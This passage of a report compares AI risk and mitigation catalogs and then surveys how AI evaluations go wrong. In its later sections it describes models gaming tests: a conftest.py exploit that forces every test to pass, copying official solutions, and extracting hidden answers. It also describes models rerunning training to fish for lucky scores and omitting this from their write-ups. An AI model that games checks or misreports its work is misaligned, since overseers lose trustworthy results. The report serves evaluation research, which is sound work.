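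The second taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of harm, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the subdomains as a checklist when reviewing the design of an AI system. The hospital could try this with the seven real risks of its symptom-checking chatbot, two of which its staff had left off their list:

| Hospital's risk | Nearest MIT subdomain |
|---|---|
| Chatbot invents medical facts | False or misleading information |
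| Chatbot reveals patient records | Compromise of privacy |
| Advice is worse for some groups of patients | Unequal performance across groups |
| Chatbot obeys instructions hidden in uploaded files | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Chatbot goes offline in an emergency | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Nurses stop checking the chatbot's advice | Overreliance and unsafe use |
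| Tests before launch overstate its accuracy | None that clearly fits |

The checklist would probably have reminded the staff about the nurses, which would have raised their list's recall from 5 in 7 to 6 in 7. Nothing in the 24 subdomains would have reminded them about the tests.

Most of the lists that MIT collected would have helped less. On average, they cover 8 of MIT's 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Only 3% cover the welfare of AI systems, and 7% cover risks from several AI systems interacting. These figures are a rough estimate of each list's recall, and probably too high, because MIT based the subdomains on what the lists contain.

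The MIT team (Slattery and colleagues) classified the risks using its own judgment and has not formally tested whether independent users would sort them the same way. The team also could not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how the risks interact. The repository is therefore useful for finding risks somebody may have forgotten, but it gives little help in deciding which to deal with first.

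### A separate database of mitigations

MIT's 831 mitigations are in another database, with a taxonomy of 4 categories and 23 subcategories. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* gives the counts:

| Category | Mitigations | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational Process | 295 | 36% | Testing & Auditing (127) |
| Governance & Oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk Management (125) |
| Transparency & Accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk Disclosure (44) |
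| Technical & Security | 101 | 12% | Model Safety Engineering (38) |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | |

Testing & Auditing is the largest of the 23 subcategories, with mitigations from 12 of the 13 source documents. It includes outside audits, bug bounties, tests for dangerous capabilities, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Protections against conflicts of interest are among the smallest, with eight mitigations from only three documents. Model Alignment, which covers methods for making AI systems follow human intentions, has nine mitigations.

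These counts measure how often the documents mention a kind of mitigation. Two documents, one from NIST and one from the British government, supply 373 of the 831 entries (45%), so their priorities strongly affect the totals. A document that breaks its advice on testing into 20 steps adds more to the count than one that gives the same advice in a paragraph. According to the MIT paper, how often a mitigation appears does not necessarily reflect its importance or how widely organizations have adopted it.

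The categories are also broad. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* found that Risk Management could include measures as different as checking a laboratory's safety plans and updating the rules for buying AI products. The database also lists Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis under Risk Management. The paper raises the concern that an organization could take nearly any action that identifies or reduces a risk and believe, or claim, that it is doing "risk management".

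### Does MIT link its risks to its mitigations?

MIT's risk and mitigation databases had no direct links between them as of April 2026. The mitigation database links each entry to its source, supporting evidence and the mitigation taxonomy, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*. It does not record which of the 1,725 risks an entry addresses, so nobody can calculate from MIT's data how many of those risks have a cataloged mitigation.

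The MIT authors know this is a gap. Many of the mitigations they collected do not specify a risk, and they call mapping mitigations to risks "a critical next step". They also noted which of their 13 sources already make such links:

| Does the document link mitigations to risks? | Documents | Mitigations in those documents |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly | 7 | 539 |
| Implicitly, by mentioning a risk in the description | 2 | 221 |
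| No | 4 | 71 |

About two-thirds of the mitigations therefore come from documents with at least some explicit links, though some of these mitigations may have none. Copying the links would be an easy way to start, and it would preserve the judgment of the people who proposed each mitigation.

Some documents in the risk repository also link risks to mitigations. For example, a 2024 MITRE report called LILAC does this for the risks it finds in 135 real incidents involving chatbots, which would be useful to the hospital. But the report is not among the 13 sources for the mitigation database, so MIT's users get its risks without the corresponding mitigations.

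In April 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative released the AI Risk Navigator, a website that brings its datasets together. Users can choose a subdomain and see the relevant risks, real incidents and governance documents side by side. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes this as "co-location rather than synthesis", with users left to work out how the items relate. Michaels was still exploring a systematic mapping between the risk and mitigation taxonomies. The initiative's guide for AI assistants says that the Navigator connects risks and mitigations "through a shared structure", which is a looser claim than saying that a particular mitigation addresses a particular risk.

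The usefulness of a mapping would depend heavily on its level of detail. The 24 risk subdomains and 23 mitigation subcategories form only 552 pairs, which a few experts could judge in a week or two. But Risk Management and Testing & Auditing could plausibly help with almost every subdomain, so almost every subdomain would count as covered and the mapping would reveal very little. The individual entries form about 1.4 million pairs. A mapping at that level could reveal real gaps, but there are too many pairs to judge by hand.

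Language models could do much of this work. When the MIT team used models from 2025 to extract mitigations, the models sometimes missed, merged or invented entries, so people had to do the extraction. The models were more useful for suggesting which category a mitigation belonged in, with a person reviewing every suggestion. Current models are much more capable, and judging a pair is more like categorizing a mitigation than extracting one. A team would still need to check a good sample of the judgments, including pairs the model had rejected, because a wrong rejection could make a risk look unmitigated.

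### IBM's Risk Atlas

IBM's catalog began as a white paper by the company's AI Ethics Board. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalog's four groups of entries: risks from a model's training data, from the way people use or attack a running model, from its output, and from non-technical matters such as governance and law. Each entry has a definition, an explanation of why the risk matters and, where possible, a public example. A label marks the risk as traditional, amplified by generative AI or specific to it. One of IBM's aims was to find risks that needed more research on measurement and mitigation.

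The graph that Vejsbjerg and colleagues present, which IBM now calls AI Atlas Nexus, joins this catalog to others, including lists from NIST, OWASP, MIT and Credo AI. Its developers store mappings between the catalogs in tables, and outsiders can contribute their own. There are five kinds of mapping, as these examples from IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* illustrate:

| Mapping | Example |
|---|---|
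| Exact | IBM's "Impact on the environment" and NIST's category for environmental impacts |
| Close | IBM's "Toxic output" and NIST's "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" |
| Broad | IBM's "Evasion attack" belongs to NIST's wider category of information security |
| Narrow | NIST's "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" includes IBM's "Harmful code generation" |
| Related | IBM's "Evasion attack" and MIT's subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks |

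These labels are more informative than a plain link, though they still depend on judgment. The fourth example is debatable because NIST's category covers content that incites violence or helps people harm themselves or break the law, while IBM's entry covers code that damages computer systems, perhaps unintentionally.

Bagehorn and colleagues describe two kinds of mitigation in the graph. Detectors are programs that run alongside an AI system and look for problems such as biased output. Recommended actions are mostly changes to how an organization works, and the team took them from NIST's guidance. NIST had already specified which risks its actions address, so at least some of the graph's links between actions and risks probably reflect NIST's judgment more than IBM's. A code comment in an earlier IBM guide, *Risk Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, gives the number of actions as 237.

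### Borrowed mitigations in the Nexus graph

IBM's "Toxic output" entry, about hateful or obscene text from a model, has neither an action nor a detector linked to it directly. A simple search for unlinked risks would therefore report it as a gap. But it has mappings to other entries that do have mitigations:

- NIST's "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" has 30 actions.
- NIST's "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content" has 14, of which 11 are also among the 30.
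- Credo AI's "Dangerous or violent content" has three actions.
- Three entries from ShieldGemma, Google's set of content filters, have one detector each.

Following the mappings one step takes a risk from no mitigations to 39 (36 different actions and three detectors). "Evasion attack" and "Impact on the environment" also have no actions of their own, so this seems to be common among IBM's entries. Anyone measuring coverage in the graph first has to decide whether to count mitigations reached through mappings.

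Where a NIST category maps exactly to an IBM entry, NIST's actions for that category should probably count as mitigations for the entry. If the mapping is close, most of the actions are likely to carry over, but somebody should read them to check. If NIST's category is broader than IBM's entry, an action might address a different part of the category. A "related" mapping is too weak on its own to show that the actions apply to the entry.

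The graph has a particularly good example of how related mappings can mislead. It stores the labels from MIT's causal taxonomy as risks, so there is a "risk" called "AI" and another called "Post-deployment". Suppose a program looks for mitigations for IBM's "Incorrect risk testing", an entry about choosing the wrong measure of a risk, and follows every mapping it finds:

Incorrect risk testing → Post-deployment → Toxic output → Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content → 30 actions

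The program would infer that measures against hateful content help with badly chosen tests. The first and third entries are alike here only in that both risks can occur after a system's release.

These labels, which are not risks, also inflate the total of 556 risks that the software loaded in November 2025. Neither "AI" nor "Post-deployment" has any actions, so a coverage calculation that included them would count both as unmitigated. The total is also too small for the graph to contain all 1,725 of MIT's entries. At least some of the risks it takes from MIT are whole subdomains, which are much broader than most of IBM's own risks. For example, "Exposure to toxic content" and "Profanity" each count once in the total.

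IBM's tool is still the most useful of these catalogs for someone assessing a particular system, because it can suggest risks from a description of it. The hospital's staff would be mistaken only if they treated the graph's blank fields as a list of unsolved problems.

### The Unified Control Framework

The Unified Control Framework (Eisenberg et al., 2025), from the AI governance software company Credo AI, is a shorter catalog designed around links between risks and controls. According to *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, it has 42 controls and names the risks they address. IBM's copy includes a Credo AI risk numbered 41, so the list of risks is probably at least as long as the list of controls. One risk can have several controls; dangerous or violent content, for example, has three.

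With so few controls, each has to be broad. Control 37, "implement AI alignment validation system", addresses the risk that an AI system pursues goals of its own that conflict with human goals or values. This control is a kind of test, and a company could build a poor one that approves every system. The framework would still show a control for the risk. The hospital's useless input filter had the same effect on its catalog, but a bad filter is easier to notice because people find out when an attack gets through. A validation system that misses a subtle problem produces the same report as it would if there were no problem.

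MIT's researchers could not fit four of the 42 controls into any of their 23 subcategories. One of the four is a program to train staff in AI literacy. The mapping of SP 800-53 to ATT&CK also left out training.

Credo AI has since built a larger Harmonized Controls Framework. In a testimonial in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us*, Eisenberg says the framework connects more than 80 risk scenarios to more than 100 controls and more than 100 regulations, and is based partly on MIT's risk repository and mitigation taxonomy.

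The catalogs borrow from one another. MIT's mitigation database took all 42 controls from Credo AI's first framework, and Credo AI then used MIT's taxonomy to organize its second. The full name of Credo AI's entry on dangerous content ends with "(IBM, 2024)", and IBM's graph includes both MIT's and Credo AI's lists. Borrowing saves work, but it makes agreement between the catalogs weak evidence that they are complete. If the first list overlooked a risk, later lists that drew on it could easily have overlooked it too.

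### Counts of neglected risks

None of these catalogs comes with a published count of risks that have no mitigation. The closest is a count of risks that laws and policies rarely address.

A joint project of MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maps documents from AGORA, CSET's collection of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents, to several taxonomies, including MIT's taxonomy of risks. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced in April that the project had mapped over 1,000 documents. A language model classified them. In an earlier round, with over 950 documents, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

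The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* lists the highest- and lowest-ranked subdomains. The page is undated, so it may describe an earlier set of documents than the April one.

| Addressed by the most documents | Addressed by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
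| Compromise of privacy | Power centralization |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The last item is uncertain because the page labels it 3.2, but in MIT's taxonomy 3.2 is pollution of the information ecosystem and environmental harm is 6.6.

AI welfare and multi-agent risks are also the two subjects that Slattery and colleagues single out as rare in lists of risks. Lawmakers in particular may be neglecting them, or nearly everyone may be. The initiative makes a similar point about rarely covered subdomains in general. Power centralization, by contrast, belongs to MIT's domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, which more than three-quarters of the risk lists discuss, so a general lack of attention is less likely to explain why there are few documents about it.

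In this collection, a governance document can cover a risk without offering a defense against it, whereas coverage in ATT&CK depends on a link to a defense. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the collection consists largely of proposed documents from the US government, most of them federal. A bill that never becomes law can therefore add to a risk's coverage. The ranking shows what American officials write about, so security risks coming first does not mean they have the best protection.

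The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the language model did not interpret "governance failure" well enough for anyone to rely on that subdomain's high position. MIT defines the term as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. The category is easy to misread because almost every AI law is meant to improve governance. A model could count a law that sets up a new regulator as coverage of governance failure, even if the law doesn't cover what happens when the regulator does its job badly. Systematic validation of the model's classifications was still under way when the initiative published the *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses the documents as they stood on March 23, 2026.

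One could also count the risks that existing software addresses. *Taxonomy-Driven Analysis of Open-Source AI Risk Mitigation Tools* (2026) examines open-source tools, on the grounds that companies cannot keep identifying and reducing harms by hand as they put more AI applications into use. Like D3FEND, a catalog of tools would favor defenses that act on digital objects. A program can filter a chatbot's answers, but the remedy for a conflict of interest is usually a rule about who may do what, so a risk that no tool addresses could still have a good mitigation.

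### Where a misleading test belongs

Of the three catalogs, only IBM's has named entries that the hospital employee who noticed that tests might overstate the chatbot's accuracy could easily find. At least four could apply. Two are about the choice of measure and of test questions, a third is described in *Lack of testing diversity risk for AI*, and the fourth is about training data.

| IBM entry | What it means | How it could happen at the hospital |
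|---|---|---|
| Incorrect risk testing | The chosen measure misses the risk or captures only part of it | The test checks whether the chatbot names the right disease, but not whether it tells people to call an ambulance |
| Unrepresentative risk testing | The test inputs differ from those the system will meet in use | The questions come from medical exams, while real patients write vaguely and misspell their symptoms |
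| Lack of testing diversity | The testing lacks input from a broad range of disciplines | Engineers design the test without asking a nurse |
| Data contamination | The training data includes the wrong material, such as data set aside for testing | The model has already seen the answers |

IBM's *AI risk atlas* lists its four testing entries under governance, a category of non-technical risks. None of their definitions requires an attacker. Bagehorn and colleagues also explain that a bad measure will lead people to misunderstand the risk, so they may not apply a mitigation they need. An evaluation failure can therefore leave other risks unmitigated, more directly than most of the catalog's other entries can.

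The entry for contamination fits less well. IBM's concern is that unsuitable data might skew the model's accuracy and affect its outcomes. For the hospital, the main harm is that contamination misleads people about the model's accuracy. Even if the test answers made the chatbot no worse, the hospital would still have bought it because of a false score.

The four definitions describe poor testing without mentioning dishonesty. Someone who deliberately picks a flattering measure would still fit the first entry, because the measure is wrong whatever the motive. But the chatbot's developer could also run a suitable test ten times and report only the best result. This evaluation malpractice would fit none of the four entries, because the measure is right, the questions are realistic, the testers have varied expertise and the training data is clean.

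MIT's causal taxonomy can record that the developer acted intentionally, but its domain taxonomy has no subdomain for a false test result. The nearest is probably governance failure, where PromptRiskDB places IBM's "Lack of testing diversity" with the causal labels human, unintentional and pre-deployment. This choice is defensible, but it groups badly designed tests with slow legislation. It also means that any coverage of faulty evaluation in the governance documents would fall in the subdomain that the language model could not adequately classify.

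PromptRiskDB lists no mitigations for the entry on lack of testing diversity because the site connects risks to mitigations through attack techniques, and this risk has none. "Include a nurse" would be an obvious mitigation. Joining a general catalog of risks to defenses from an attack catalog can therefore make risks without an attacker look unsolvable.

The mitigation catalogs list evaluation mainly as a solution, but testing can itself fail. MIT's 127 entries for Testing & Auditing rest on the assumption that a test will give somebody a reason to act. Some mitigations in other categories could help keep testers honest, including whistleblower protection (10 entries), access for outside researchers (19) and measures on conflicts of interest (8). The closest entry to the problem of a developer reporting only the best of ten results may be "Avoiding hype", which is advice to AI companies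 not to release models in ways that create hype, for example by overstating results. It is one of the 16 mitigations that MIT could not classify.

Some of the 1,725 risks in MIT's repository concern testing, so a text search will find more than the list of subdomains suggests. But the repository probably misses the most detailed ones because of how it chose its sources. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications of risk, so they excluded documents that covered only one category of risk or that focused on how organizations assess risks. They added both rules after registering their plan for the review, to keep only the most relevant documents. The rules suit a general catalog, but both could exclude a list devoted to the ways AI evaluations fail.

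## How AI evaluations go wrong

The catalogs list testing mainly as a mitigation, but flawed testing can weaken other mitigations, because a test is often the main reason to believe that they work. OpenAI (2026) warns in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

### One faulty test and two safeguards

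Suppose a hospital's chatbot has two safeguards against dangerous advice. One program blocks suspicious answers, and another passes worrying conversations to a nurse. Each misses 10% of the dangerous answers. If their misses are independent, 1% of the dangerous answers (10% of 10%) get past both.

The hospital knows how good the safeguards are only because the vendor tested them, using the same test for both. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that this test was faulty and hid the fact that neither safeguard works at all. The share of dangerous answers that the hospital should expect to get through is then:

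0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

That is about 6%, six times the hospital's estimate. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault defeats safeguards that seem independent.

More safeguards of the same kind would help less than the hospital expects. A third safeguard that also misses 10% would cut the hospital's estimate of the share missed from 1% to 0.1%. But if that 10% rating came from the same test as the others, the expected share would fall only from 6% to about 5.1%. Halving the chance that the test is faulty would lower it to about 3.5%, even without the third safeguard.

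These numbers are invented, and assuming that both safeguards fail completely is pessimistic. If each still caught half of the dangerous answers when the test was faulty, about 2.2% would get through, more than double the hospital's estimate. A risk-to-mitigation graph would look the same either way, with two mitigations linked to the risk.

### Error, malpractice and gaming

Some false results are honest errors, such as a mistake in the answer key. Others come from malpractice by the people who run or report the test. Malpractice can be careless, as when a developer publishes a score without checking whether the model was trained on the questions, or deliberate, as when a developer leaves out the bad runs. The model can also game the test by finding a way to score well without doing the task. The developer may not intend this, but reporting the score after noticing the trick would be malpractice.

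Researchers have not yet settled on the term "evaluation malpractice," so anyone searching a catalog for this kind of failure should try several terms. Some researchers borrow "questionable research practices" from psychology, where it means bad practices that fall short of fraud. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, discusses misaligned incentives and the gaming of benchmark results.

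Honest errors can affect a large part of a test, even when experts wrote it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research group Epoch AI, with support from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

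An error in an answer key usually makes models look worse, because their correct answers are marked wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January Epoch found a fault in its grading of one problem. When it regraded the old answers, it found that five versions of OpenAI's models had solved that problem. In a test for a dangerous skill, such as helping somebody make a weapon, scores that are too low would lead a developer to think that a model is safer than it is.

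### Contamination

Test questions can reach a model through the web pages that developers collect for training, or less directly, for instance when users paste them into a chatbot and the developer later trains on those conversations.

The effect on a score is easy to estimate if the model gets every memorized question right:

score = m + (1 − m) × a

A model that has memorized some of a test's questions can outscore a better model. If a hospital's chatbot would answer 60% of new medical questions correctly but has memorized a fifth of the test, it scores 68%, because it gets all of the memorized questions right and 60% of the rest. A rival that has memorized nothing and answers 65% correctly would score lower, even though it would be the better choice.

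The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task is a real problem from an open-source project, so its solution is usually public. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that AI companies promote new models with scores on tests like this, and that other companies use those scores to choose their tools.

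OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, contamination and flawed tests. It discusses contamination in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the tests could reject a correct solution that differed from the expected one, and others checked for things the task had never asked for.

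OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which it had created to remove impossible tasks from an older benchmark. Less than five months later, it audited SWE-bench Pro too and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. This suggests that careful people can repeatedly miss serious flaws, and that a flawed test is weak evidence of malpractice by its makers.

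### The best of many tries

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into a score for each language model, even though many pairs are never compared directly.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analyzed about two million contests between 243 models from 42 developers on Chatbot Arena. The site ranks models by having users vote between pairs of answers. The paper found that Arena let some developers test several versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The paper found no private versions from academic labs.

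Picking the best score inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is partly luck, because it depends on which questions and voters a version happens to get, and the top score will tend to belong to a lucky version. If the luck follows a bell curve, then:

expected best score = true score + k × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much a single score varies by chance, and k grows with the number of versions. Singh and colleagues report margins of error of a little over 20 points either way for one small model. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points.

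| Equally good versions | k | Expected inflation on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. The gap is also small in practice, since voters would prefer the higher-scoring model only about 52% of the time, but a developer that published only the better score would have gained several places.

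*The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes entering two different versions of a larger model on the leaderboard, where they scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality, and a developer that releases the better version has done nothing wrong. The paper's simulations suggest larger gains from private testing, but the figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another.

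The study shows that Meta had an opportunity to pick a lucky score. It cannot show how much Meta gained, if anything, because the researchers had no access to the private scores. The paper discloses that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers accept that private testing can have good reasons, such as letting the public try models still in development.

Arena's organizers rejected the charge of unfairness, arguing that a company that submits fewer models than its rivals has not been treated worse. Meta said in April 2025 that it experiments with many custom versions of its models. Arena's rules allowed the practice, so whether it was malpractice is debatable. The clearer problem is that leaderboard readers did not know a score might be the best of 27.

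### Choosing what to report

A developer can get a similar benefit from a single model by testing it under several conditions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes research by Epoch AI in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the configuration. Testing programs differ in settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Among those Epoch compared, one sets the temperature to 0, another to 0.5 and a third to 1.

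None of these settings is wrong, so a developer that reports 80% has accurately reported one run. The report is misleading if the developer tried several settings and compared its best score with a rival's score from a single run. Readers can't tell whether this happened without a list of all the runs.

Contracts can also limit what readers learn. The nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. According to METR (2026), the review was meant to catch confidential information and did not change the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore advises the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

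If developers can veto evaluation reports, the published ones may be more favorable than the full set, and outsiders cannot count the missing ones. There is little reason to suspect that METR's report was censored, since it is unflattering and it is reasonable for a company to protect its secrets.

### Tests that measure something else

A test can be free of errors and still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers guard against this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts chose 445 to review in detail.

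The experts asked whether each paper defined what it wanted to measure, chose suitable tasks, and gave reasons to believe its results:

- 78% of the papers defined the ability or quality they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has many possible meanings.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.
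- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

The last figure means that in most of these papers, a reader cannot tell whether one model beat another by more than luck. The rankings may still be right, since a large gap can be convincing without a formal test. The experts' judgments are also somewhat uncertain. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. The review covers academic papers up to 2024, so it provides little evidence about the private safety tests that companies run before a release.

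Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it does not predict how the model will handle awkward numbers. The hospital has the same problem with exam questions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* points out that passing an exam is only a small part of what doctors do.

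Training for a particular test can widen the gap between score and ability, even if no test questions leak. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track the Arena rankings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data did little to improve its performance on other tasks. Companies with many models on the site collect much more of this data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena data.

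Sometimes it isn't clear which model a test has measured. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some sensitive requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers dealt with this. Artificial Analysis counted the weaker model's answers, so its scores reflect both models. Vals AI published one set of scores that included those answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. A separate log recorded the switch to Opus 4.8, so a tester who looked only at the answers could have missed it.

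Whether an evaluation's score should count the weaker model's answers depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A hospital that wants to know what its patients will experience should count them, because patients will get those answers too. Someone who wants to know how dangerous Fable 5 would be without its safeguards should exclude them.

### Full marks without solving a task

Many newer benchmarks test agents, so the scoring software has to inspect what the agent did, and the agent may be able to interfere with that software. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built a program that exploited such weaknesses in eight popular benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the program scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on another and 73% on the last without solving any tasks.

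Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, extended this work the following month with BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for flaws in a benchmark and then write a working exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions that a model would have during a real test. On SWE-bench Verified, nine lines of code are enough:

1. The agent submits its changes to a program, and the scoring software runs the official tests in the same environment.
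2. Before doing so, the software restores the official test files in case the agent has altered them. It leaves any new files alone.
3. The agent has added a new file called conftest.py, which the testing program loads automatically.
4. The code in that file changes the result of every test to "passed", and the scoring software accepts this.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them. The flaws fall into eight classes. In some benchmarks the agent could access the correct answers, and in others the scoring software ran code that the agent had written. A flaw that affects every task matters more than dozens that each affect only one task.

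Fixing these flaws is harder than finding them. When a coding agent patched each benchmark, the original exploits mostly stopped working, but BenchJack then searched for new ones and found that only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. After three rounds of patching, that share was below 10% on those four benchmarks. It was zero on two of them, meaning BenchJack found no more exploits, though some may remain. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable after the first patch because the agent and the scoring software share an environment, so a lasting fix would require a redesign.

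These experiments show that cheating is possible, but not that published scores come from it, and most scores probably come largely from real work. The more immediate worry is that people give so much weight to small differences in scores. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced the model by leading with its score of 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.0 for the previous model. The version of Terminal-Bench that Wang and colleagues examined has 89 tasks, so 0.8 points is less than one task.

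### Cheating by the tested model

Models sometimes find such tricks without anyone asking them to. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developer reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. In roughly a quarter of its correct answers, the model had looked through the project's history and copied the official solution. Counting those answers as failures would lower its score to about 61%. The model could probably have solved some of those tasks without copying, so its true score is likely between 61% and 81.4%.

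METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluation's result can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by the time skilled people need. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

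| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its usual method of counting cheating as failure is sensible, but it could understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

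METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is reasonable, but if the model had cheated on those benchmarks too, their scores could be wrong in the same direction.

OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model sometimes cheats, Buntz reports, and OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company. METR took this openness as a good sign, but warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. A good result on an honesty test is therefore hard to interpret if the model can recognize the test. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment.

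Models can also misreport their own results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had not seen the human method, which teaches a model from its earlier mistakes. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips.

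GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. When progress stalled, both models repeated almost identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its own out.

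This is the same trick as publishing the best of many private scores on Chatbot Arena, except that the models themselves picked the best score. Owen and Bye are unsure how much was deliberate cheating rather than confusion, although the transcripts show that both models recognized the effect on their scores. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest on the task but had probably memorized the published method. It searched the code for the method's name but did not mention it in the write-up.

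Developers increasingly use AI to do their research, including testing other AI systems. If a model repeats a safety test until the result looks good and omits the repeats from its report, the developer could pass on a false result without knowing. Epoch's researchers found the reruns in their experiment because they checked each submission and read the models' reasoning.

### How common is malpractice?

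Nobody knows how common deliberate malpractice is in AI evaluation. The studies above document particular cases or show what could be done, but none measures how often it happens. To tell deliberate contamination from accidental, for example, an investigator would need training data, internal messages and a complete list of runs, and developers rarely publish any of these.

Outside reviewers often lack the information they need to judge quality. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched a program to audit benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) announced that one more benchmark had passed, three were flawed, and four did not provide enough information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how many are flawed in general, and a flaw is not evidence of dishonesty. But if experts could not assess half of these benchmarks,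 a hospital has little chance of assessing benchmarks itself.

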